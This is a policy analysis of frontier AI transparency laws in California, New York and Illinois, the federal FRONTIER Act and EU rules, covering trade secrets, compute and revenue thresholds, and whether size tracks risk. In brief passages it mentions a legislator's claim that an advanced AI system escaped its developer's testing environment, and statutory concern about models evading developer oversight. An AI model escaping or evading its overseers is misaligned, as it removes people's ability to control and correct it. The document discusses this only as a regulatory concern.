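# Limiting AI Transparency Duties to Frontier Developers While Protecting Trade Secrets

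## What frontier developers are asked to disclose, and why the duties are limited

AI transparency laws require AI developers to disclose which dangers they test their models for, what they do about those dangers, and what has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law since September 2025, and a bill before Congress would override much of all three. The three state laws apply only to developers of the largest and most advanced models. They also let those developers protect commercial secrets by disclosing in general terms or by giving the details only to a few trusted readers.

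*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Because a statute needs a more precise definition, the three states use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer also meets a size test and has additional duties.

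### A test result that a rival could use

Suppose a company has trained a new model that only its own staff can use so far. Its testers find that the model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, including the steps that earlier models got wrong. To get this result, the testers trained the model further on laboratory records, connected it to specialist software and had it attempt each problem many times. Their write-up explains all of this.

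The write-up contains a warning that governments and the public have good reason to want. It also contains a method for getting more ability out of a model, which a rival could copy for an ordinary commercial purpose such as drug discovery. Some of the same pages might help someone make the virus, but that is a security reason for secrecy, not a competitive one. If the company published the finding without the method, readers could not tell whether the testers had tried hard or whether a better test would have found something worse.

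The example is invented, but it is close to a real case. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (quoted in Bommasani et al.).

### What the statutes require

Frontier developers make most of the required disclosures in two published documents. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a guide to the New York statute by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the New York and California versions of these documents as identical.

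The frontier AI framework is a standing document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must publish the framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

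Each transparency report covers one model, and the frontier developer must publish it no later than the day it deploys that model. Smaller frontier developers publish a short report that gives a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, and the intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card, the technical document that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish with a new model, if it includes the required items.

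*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to many people in separate conversations, however large the total harm.

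Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. In the virus case, the company has not deployed the model, so it owes no transparency report. Its framework still applies, because a framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Once enforcement begins in New York in January 2027, large frontier developers will also have to send a state office a confidential written summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A New York official could therefore receive a summary of the finding within about three months, while the public might hear nothing until the model is released.

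In the press release for the federal bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin says that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She argues that such incidents should not be kept secret. A disclosure duty that began only at release might not cover incidents that happen during testing.

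### Who needs to know

People want this information for different reasons, and the reasons call for different readers.

Holding companies to their commitments requires public disclosure. When a company publishes what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger, journalists, academics, customers and its own employees can compare its conduct with that statement. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often put public disclosure first, because people outside government are often the first to identify harms and government resources are limited. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that if the law makes it an offence for a developer to lie about following its published framework, existing whistleblower protections cover an employee who reports the lie. None of this requires much technical detail. In the virus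 case, the public would need to know what level of ability the company had promised to treat as dangerous and whether it kept that promise, but would not need the laboratory records.

Governments need to be warned about a dangerous ability or a stolen model while officials can still act, which may be well before release. The warning can go to a single office in confidence. Publishing it immediately could make things worse by showing attackers which company's weights to target. The warning has to be specific enough to act on, which usually requires more detail than a public summary contains.

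Letting outside researchers check a company's claims requires the most detailed disclosure. To verify that a model stayed below the danger threshold, a researcher needs to know how the testers tried to push it over, or needs access to the model to try it directly. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to say how long outside evaluators had with a model, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. They also note that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research. The conflict with trade secrets is worst here because the method the researcher needs to examine is what the company wants to keep from its rivals.

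### Two separate limits

Lawmakers have answered with a limit on who must disclose and a limit on how much each reader gets.

The argument for limiting who must disclose is mostly about cost. Anthropic proposed covering only the largest developers to avoid burdening startups whose models pose little risk of catastrophe. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, used the same reasoning in the release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describing the target as a "handful of companies". The New York statute limits detail for other reasons, letting developers redact a transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public security or national security if they describe and justify what they removed.

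Limits on who must disclose and on how much they must disclose usually appear in the same bills, but they are independent choices, and existing rules combine them differently. Some rules cover many developers and require little detail. The EU's AI Act, as Bommasani and colleagues report, calls for a public summary of training data for every general-purpose model on the EU market, and a 2024 California law, AB 2013, requires public disclosure about the data used to build generative AI systems. The federal bill does nearly the reverse for its top tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a few very large developers would have to open unredacted records, at any time, to an independent verification organization rather than to the public. This organization is a licensed outside body that assesses whether the developers' precautions are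 adequate. New York requires only quarterly summaries, from a few companies, to a single office.

The arguments for exempting small firms also do not justify letting large ones withhold information. A ten-person startup cannot afford a compliance department, but that is no reason to let a company the size of Google redact a test method. A startup's secrets may also be as valuable to it as Google's are to Google, so exempting small firms does not settle what a fair duty would let a covered firm withhold.

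### How the laws came about

- 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed foundation models at the federal level; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, to be able to shut it down completely, and to undergo annual outside audits.
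- June 2025: A working group that Newsom had asked for advice published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.
- July 2025: Anthropic proposed a transparency rule for the largest developers only, with a public framework and a system card, both open to redaction.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.
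- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, and in March 2026 an amendment brought its scope and penalties much closer to California's.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, the first of the state laws to require a yearly independent audit.
- July 23, 2026: A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California's legislators dropped most requirements other than disclosure. They removed the shutdown requirement, the pre-training rules and the audits, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final text also removed some testing disclosures. Transparency was what could pass after SB 1047 was vetoed. But audit requirements returned within a year, first in Illinois and then in the federal bill, so lawmakers have not moved steadily toward disclosure alone.

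The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would prohibit states from imposing their own duties on developers for frontier transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. According to the summary from Trahan's office, it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. *US HB9925* (2026), LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still pending there in September. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, so the details of the July bill may change.

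### The California report on trade secrets

Newsom asked for the report the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. The report endorses no bill. It takes a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy draws on what developers say, because they know their own technology best, and gives others the means to check it. The report supports this with history, including that of the energy industry, where companies did not fully share their climate change research with policymakers or the public. It adds that it does not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco firms to AI developers.

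Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with trade secrets, as it can with privacy and security. Their main reply is that companies have not yet reached the Pareto frontier, the set of positions where gaining on one value means losing on another. A company well short of that frontier can disclose more with little or no harm to its competitive position. They add that companies have already produced much of the information for their own use.

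The report relies on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce them, 32% for where training data came from, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement and are consistent with the report's argument, but they do not prove it. An average cannot show whether developers scored badly because they never wrote the information up or because they withheld what rivals would pay for. The report introduces its claim with the words "strongly believe" and does not estimate how much of the undisclosed material is really secret.

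On trade secrets, they propose asking what competitors already know. Publishing information that rivals already have does little harm to a company's competitive advantage. In the virus case, if every leading developer already gives its models extra training and many attempts in such tests, the company loses almost nothing by saying that it did so too. It might lose more by disclosing the particular laboratory records. This seems the right question, but it is hard for an outsider to answer, because a reader of one company's redacted report cannot see what the other companies know. A regulator who receives unredacted reports from all of them could compare them.

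The report also suggests that developers could give the government sensitive commercial information that is too difficult to publish. Bommasani and colleagues think the risk is small if the government can assure good information security. They say a certified and credible third-party auditor may also be a suitable recipient, depending on the policy's aim. On security, they say general facts about a model's risks can be public, but the details of a specific vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it.

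Sending trade secrets to the government works well for warning it, but much less well for the other purposes of disclosure. The public cannot hold a company to its word using documents it never sees, and outside researchers get nothing to test. The suggestion is also somewhat at odds with the report's case for public disclosure, which rests partly on the government's limited resources, because it gives the most technical material to the government. The report does warn of a related danger, "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information but nothing of substance changes. Its proposed remedy is public disclosure, along with a concrete plan for how someone will analyse the information and base decisions on it.

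## How a law decides which developers are covered

A law that covers only a few companies needs a test each company can use to tell whether it is covered. California's SB 53 contains a good standard for judging such tests. The statute, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can determine before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

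Legislators can base coverage on training compute, revenue, development spending, number of users, or measured capability, or they can list developers by name. Each approach has weaknesses, and most of the laws combine training compute with a financial measure.

### Training compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and the share of that peak they achieved. Or it can start from the model and use an approximation:

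C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run each token through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

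For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% under the American threshold of 10^26. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 50,000 of these chips would finish the training in about 45 days. A later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes, might add 10% to the computation and take four or five more days on the same chips. That would raise the total to 1.056 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model, because the three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act all count the developer's later training along with the original run.

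Compute is the best numerical test for timing, because a developer has to plan its training run and can calculate the total beforehand. The laws can therefore cover a company from the start of training, and the definition in SB 53 includes computing power that the company "intends to use". So the developer in the example is a frontier developer from the first day if it always planned the extra round, or from the start of that round if it decided on it later.

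Counting training compute is harder than applying the formula. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute it spent producing such data if the data are not public, including data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It need not count evaluations, failed experiments, or the separate models it used to score answers during training. The American definitions contain no such rules, so two companies could train identical models, read "computing for the original training run" differently, and reach opposite conclusions in good faith about whether the law covers them.

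The European Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For a figure of 9.6 × 10^25, that margin gives a range of about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. A developer this close to a threshold could defend a claim to be either above or below it.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold, because they need the parameter and token counts or the chip-hours, which developers often keep secret. The state laws do not require a transparency report to give the compute figure, and a company that concludes it is below the threshold has nothing to file, so state officials would not ordinarily see its calculation. EU regulators get somewhat more information. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or expecting to meet it, and must include their estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases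 AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Except for some open-source models, providers below the threshold must still keep technical documentation of the training process, which the authorities can request.

A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model appears to fall outside the California and New York laws unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. In the EU, a company that changes one of the most powerful models enough to count as the provider of the result takes on the same duties as the original provider, but only for its modified version.

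### Revenue and development spending

Compute picks out the model. To decide which frontier developers can bear heavier duties, the American laws then look at money.

California, New York and Illinois all set this threshold at gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The definitions in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely match California's on this point. All revenue counts, not only revenue from AI. The revenue of affiliates (any parent, subsidiary or sister company) also counts, so a small AI lab owned by a supermarket chain could meet the threshold through the chain's grocery sales.

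Revenue is easy to check for publicly listed companies, which publish audited accounts, and much harder to check for private ones. A revenue test is also slow to take effect. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, whatever it trained or released in the meantime. The benefit of this delay is that the developer knows its status for the whole of 2028.

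A test based on development spending can cover a company before it has a product, because the company has to pay for chips and staff first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. The spending counts however the company records it, so a company cannot avoid the test by changing its accounting. But no standard line in a company's accounts matches this definition, so an outsider could not calculate the total from its annual report.

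The bill measures revenue and spending together over the preceding 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of every month. A developer can therefore enter a tier in the middle of a year. If it does so after the law has been in force for a year, it would have 90 days to publish its framework. It can also leave a tier when a year of high spending falls outside the 36-month period.

The bill requires revenue above $50 million over the three years for the lower of its two upper tiers. This is an average of just under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state figure. The requirement of at least $1 billion in spending largely determines which developers are covered, and the revenue condition mainly excludes companies that sell almost nothing.

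The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", while the state laws include control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill leaves out a direct parent or subsidiary. This is probably a drafting error, but it could determine which tier a lab falls into if the lab's revenue is booked by its parent company.

With its 2025 proposal, Anthropic suggested thresholds on the order of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. It presented these figures as examples from internal discussion and invited start-ups to suggest others. The proposal would combine them with thresholds for computing power, computing cost and performance in evaluations, but it gave no numbers for these.

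### Users, capability and names

A law can use a model's number of users to decide whether its developer is covered, since this measures how widely people rely on the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, a bill by Representative Don Beyer, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules. It would cover a company whose model meets any one of four criteria: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads if people typically download it once, training compute above 10^26 operations, or risky capability.

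A user count is available only after release. The company that runs the model can count its own users, but H.R. 8094 also includes people who use other businesses' products built on the model, and the company would need those businesses' figures to count them. A download site can count downloads but not the copies people make afterwards.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to the risks that concern lawmakers, but it is the hardest to administer. H.R. 8094 covers models that show, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or several other interests, but it sets no score and names no test. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that under the EU's standard, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities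 match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

Nobody can apply a capability test before the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. In the virus example of the previous section, the testers found the dangerous ability only after extra training and many attempts at each problem. A company that ran a few quick tests could have sincerely concluded that its model was not capable enough for the law to cover. If coverage depends on the developer's own tests, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly. An independent tester would reduce this problem but would need access to the model before anyone had established that the law applied.

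A law could instead name the companies it covers, which would avoid this measurement. Every company would know whether it was covered before training a model. But the list would be out of date as soon as a new company caught up, and its writers could favor or punish particular firms. None of the laws discussed here defines its coverage this way, although the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 applies to the companies that signed it. The closest equivalent in EU law is the Commission's power to designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its training data.

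Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require developers that meet the test for a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, and the authorities then publish the names of those that have filed. This gives outsiders a modest check, since a journalist or a rival can notice who is missing and ask why.

### The thresholds side by side

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from its July text, which the sponsors have since revised.

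| Law or proposal | Status | Basic test | Test for heavier duties | Period for the money test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In effect from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
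| Illinois, SB 315 | In effect from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Pending in the House | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months, with affiliates |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Pending in the House | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, with affiliates |
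| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission may also designate a model | None | None |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Proposal | Computing and evaluation thresholds, without figures | Revenue of about $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of about $1 billion | One year |
| H.R. 8094 | In House committee since March 2026 | Any one of: risky capability, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10^26 operations | None | None |

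The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. The model with 400 billion parameters would cross it after about 4.2 trillion of its 40 trillion training tokens. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

New York and California use the same numerical thresholds, but New York limits its law's coverage further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research.

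The laws also differ in how they treat open-source models. H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models, however powerful they are. The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The three state definitions do not distinguish between open and closed models.

### Four invented companies

Suppose four companies each let people in the United States and Europe use a model through a website. None of the models is open source.

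- The **incumbent** earned $20 billion last year and has spent $30 billion on AI development over three years. Its models are well above 10^26.
- The **research lab** has spent $5 billion over three years, including $2 billion last year. Its model used 3 × 10^26 operations. It gives the model away and has no revenue.
- The **specialist** has earned $80 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion, in equal yearly amounts. Its model used 2 × 10^26 operations.
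- The **distiller** trained a small model to imitate a larger company's frontier model, using 3 × 10^25 operations. The copy is nearly as good as the original and brings in $600 million a year.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Anthropic's examples | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Large frontier developer | Very large tier | Systemic risk presumed | Covered | Covered |
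| Research lab | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only | Systemic risk presumed | Covered, by spending | Covered, by compute |
| Specialist | Frontier developer only | Large tier | Systemic risk presumed | Below both money examples | Covered, by compute |
| Distiller | Outside | Outside | Systemic risk presumed | Passes on revenue; compute line unknown | Probably covered, by capability |

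The result is strangest for the research lab. It has spent five times what the FRONTIER Act requires for the large tier, but the bill also requires revenue, and the lab has none. It would have to publish a transparency report for each release and report critical safety incidents. It would not have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit, or send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Yet a lab with no customers may use its models mostly internally, where those summaries would be most informative. Anthropic's version requires developers to meet either the revenue or the spending test, so it includes the lab.

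If a business with $10 billion of annual revenue bought the lab, the lab would become a large frontier developer under the state laws, even if it trained nothing new, because its new affiliate's revenue would count.

The federal bill is stricter for the specialist. The specialist's revenue averages about $27 million a year, far below the state threshold, but its total spending and revenue put it in the large federal tier, where it would need a framework and a yearly audit. The very large tier has a much higher threshold. A company that earned $600 million every year would be a large frontier developer in all three states, but its $1.8 billion over 36 months would be far below the $5 billion that would trigger assessment by an IVO.

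None of the American rules based on compute cover the distiller. Its revenue makes no difference, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission does not require developers to count the larger model's compute either, so the EU rules cover the distiller only because their threshold is low enough to include its own training run. Whether a law should cover a model like this depends on how well training compute indicates danger, which the next section discusses.

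### Why New York dropped its cost test

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also included any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

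Compute cost meant the price of the final training run at average published American cloud rates on the day training began, regardless of what the company had paid. The developer assessed this cost itself.

New York made the change because Governor Hochul required alignment with California as a condition of her approval, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. A company that has to comply in both states now needs to do the calculation only once.

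The cost test was also flawed because, as computing became cheaper, developers would have had to train ever larger models before the law applied to them. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, which costs $100 million at a cloud price of about $1.78 per chip-hour. If the price fell to $1.50, an identical model would cost about $84 million to train and would not be a frontier model under New York's definition.

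The revenue test avoids that problem, but under it the research lab owes only the lighter duties in New York's amended act. With $5 billion spent, the lab would almost certainly have passed the original act's threshold of $100 million in compute costs and owed the full set.

The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in its present form, repealed the original article, including its clause on distilled models, and replaced it with one whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

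Losing this clause had a limited effect. At $2 per chip-hour, the distiller's run would have cost about $34 million, well over the $5 million threshold, so its product would have been a frontier model under the original act. But the company would have had no duties under the act unless it had spent about $66 million more on compute for other frontier models, which would have made it a large developer. The clause would therefore mostly have covered the smaller, cheaper models of companies already covered for their biggest ones, and not a start-up that made one good copy on a modest budget. Covering those cheaper models would still have been useful, since they may be the ones a company's customers mostly use.

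### How the numbers can change

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated in this field, and the laws differ in who may change it. In the states, only the legislature can change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The office that administers New York's act will include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois statute provides for the same from 2029.

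California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The federal bills would let an agency change the thresholds. H.R. 8094 would let the Federal Trade Commission raise or lower the numbers of users, downloads and operations. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

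A law could reasonably let an agency raise the thresholds but not lower them. Inflation and cheaper hardware will push more companies above a fixed threshold, including some that the sponsors never meant to burden, and an agency can correct for this faster than Congress can. Requiring an act of Congress for any reduction also protects small developers from an agency that wants to widen its reach.

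But the bill's own criteria could also justify lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If a dangerous ability that once took 1.2 × 10^26 operations came to take 6 × 10^25, a company could build a model with that ability and stay below the threshold. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that the threshold was too high, they would have no power to lower it. The states could not impose transparency duties of their own either, because the bill would prohibit that.

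## Whether size is a good guide to risk

The thresholds in these laws rest on the idea that the biggest developers are the ones to worry about. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The gravest risks appear first in the most capable models.
2. Training compute and money show which models those are.
3. Small developers would bear costs out of proportion to the benefit of covering them.
4. So duties should start at a high threshold.

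Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes most of this argument and adds that, in practice, governments can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive data centers. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if algorithms improved so much that developers needed far less of it.

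### Where dangers first appear

The claim about the most capable models is mostly right for new abilities. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) comment on an early version of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They observe that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to be widely used in new settings and to show unexpected abilities that pose unique risks, but they allow for exceptions among specialized models. A small model trained only on virus genomes, for example, might be dangerous. The state laws would not cover such a model at any size, because they apply only to general-purpose models trained on broad data.

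Some dangers come from the company and not from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer whose strongest model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and whose much weaker second model has that knowledge. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A rival government might also steal a valuable algorithm, and testing models would not reveal that risk. Most of these examples still involve large developers, so they are a stronger argument against assessing models one at a time than against using size as a guide to risk.

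The claim also covers only where a danger first appears. An ability that only the best model has this year will later reach cheaper models, which more people will use and fewer will monitor. How soon that happens depends on how closely ability tracks compute and spending.

### How well compute and money track ability

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the older view that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability. This correlation was convenient for regulators while developers got most of their gains from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could see which companies were gathering the resources and roughly predict how good the next model would be, but sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

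In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047's compute threshold almost certainly would not have covered it. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. These models also do better when they have more time to reason about a question, but the American thresholds do not count the compute used to answer questions.

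Arnold and Bernardo reply that when models do the same amount of thinking, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better. Compute is therefore still useful for ranking models. But lawmakers who worry about mass casualties need to know whether a model exceeds a fixed level of danger, and a small model with plenty of time to think might exceed it.

Distillation weakens the link between size and risk more directly. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from a powerful one, including pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantization (storing the network's numbers less precisely). As a result, two models with the same abilities can fall under different rules.

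A new AI ability soon stops being scarce, as falling prices show. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

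Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly declines of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks the market. The cheapest model matters more for judging a threshold, since one cheap model with a dangerous ability is enough to create a risk.

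All these figures are for running models, but the thresholds are based on training compute. A developer can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which may not save any training compute. So a 13-fold fall in price does not mean that an equally capable model takes only a thirteenth of the operations to train.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a further problem because the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the open-model threat is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. That is reassuring about competition for customers but much less so about misuse, because someone who wants help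 with a weapon has good reason to prefer a copy that nobody monitors, even if it costs more.

Revenue is a weaker guide to risk than compute because it measures sales. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, says legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. They seem to have settled the figure by bargaining, and it is probably a better indicator of which developers can afford a compliance department than of which might cause a disaster.

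### What a high threshold can still do

Leading developers keep increasing their training compute while others catch up. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. Maldonado says that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, now puts the leaders at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. These figures are consistent, because a tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, or about 20 months at that rate.

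The American threshold is therefore about a tenth of the compute the leading developers use, so it also covers models somewhat smaller than theirs. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, another developer could reach the same ability with less than 10^26 operations in a little over three years. If they cut it tenfold each year, it would take one year, and distillation could be faster still.

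A fixed threshold covers more models over time. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the frontier. The threshold can therefore cover many harmless models, and it can still miss a dangerous distilled model.

To provide a warning, though, transparency duties need only cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability. In the virus example, if the leading developer has to report its finding, officials may have some months before a cheap copy exists. They could use that time to tighten checks on people who order DNA, or to prepare treatments. This is the best reason for a high threshold, and falling costs strengthen it, because an early warning is more useful when an ability spreads quickly. But the warning has to reach someone who will act on it, and it gives nobody control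 over the copies.

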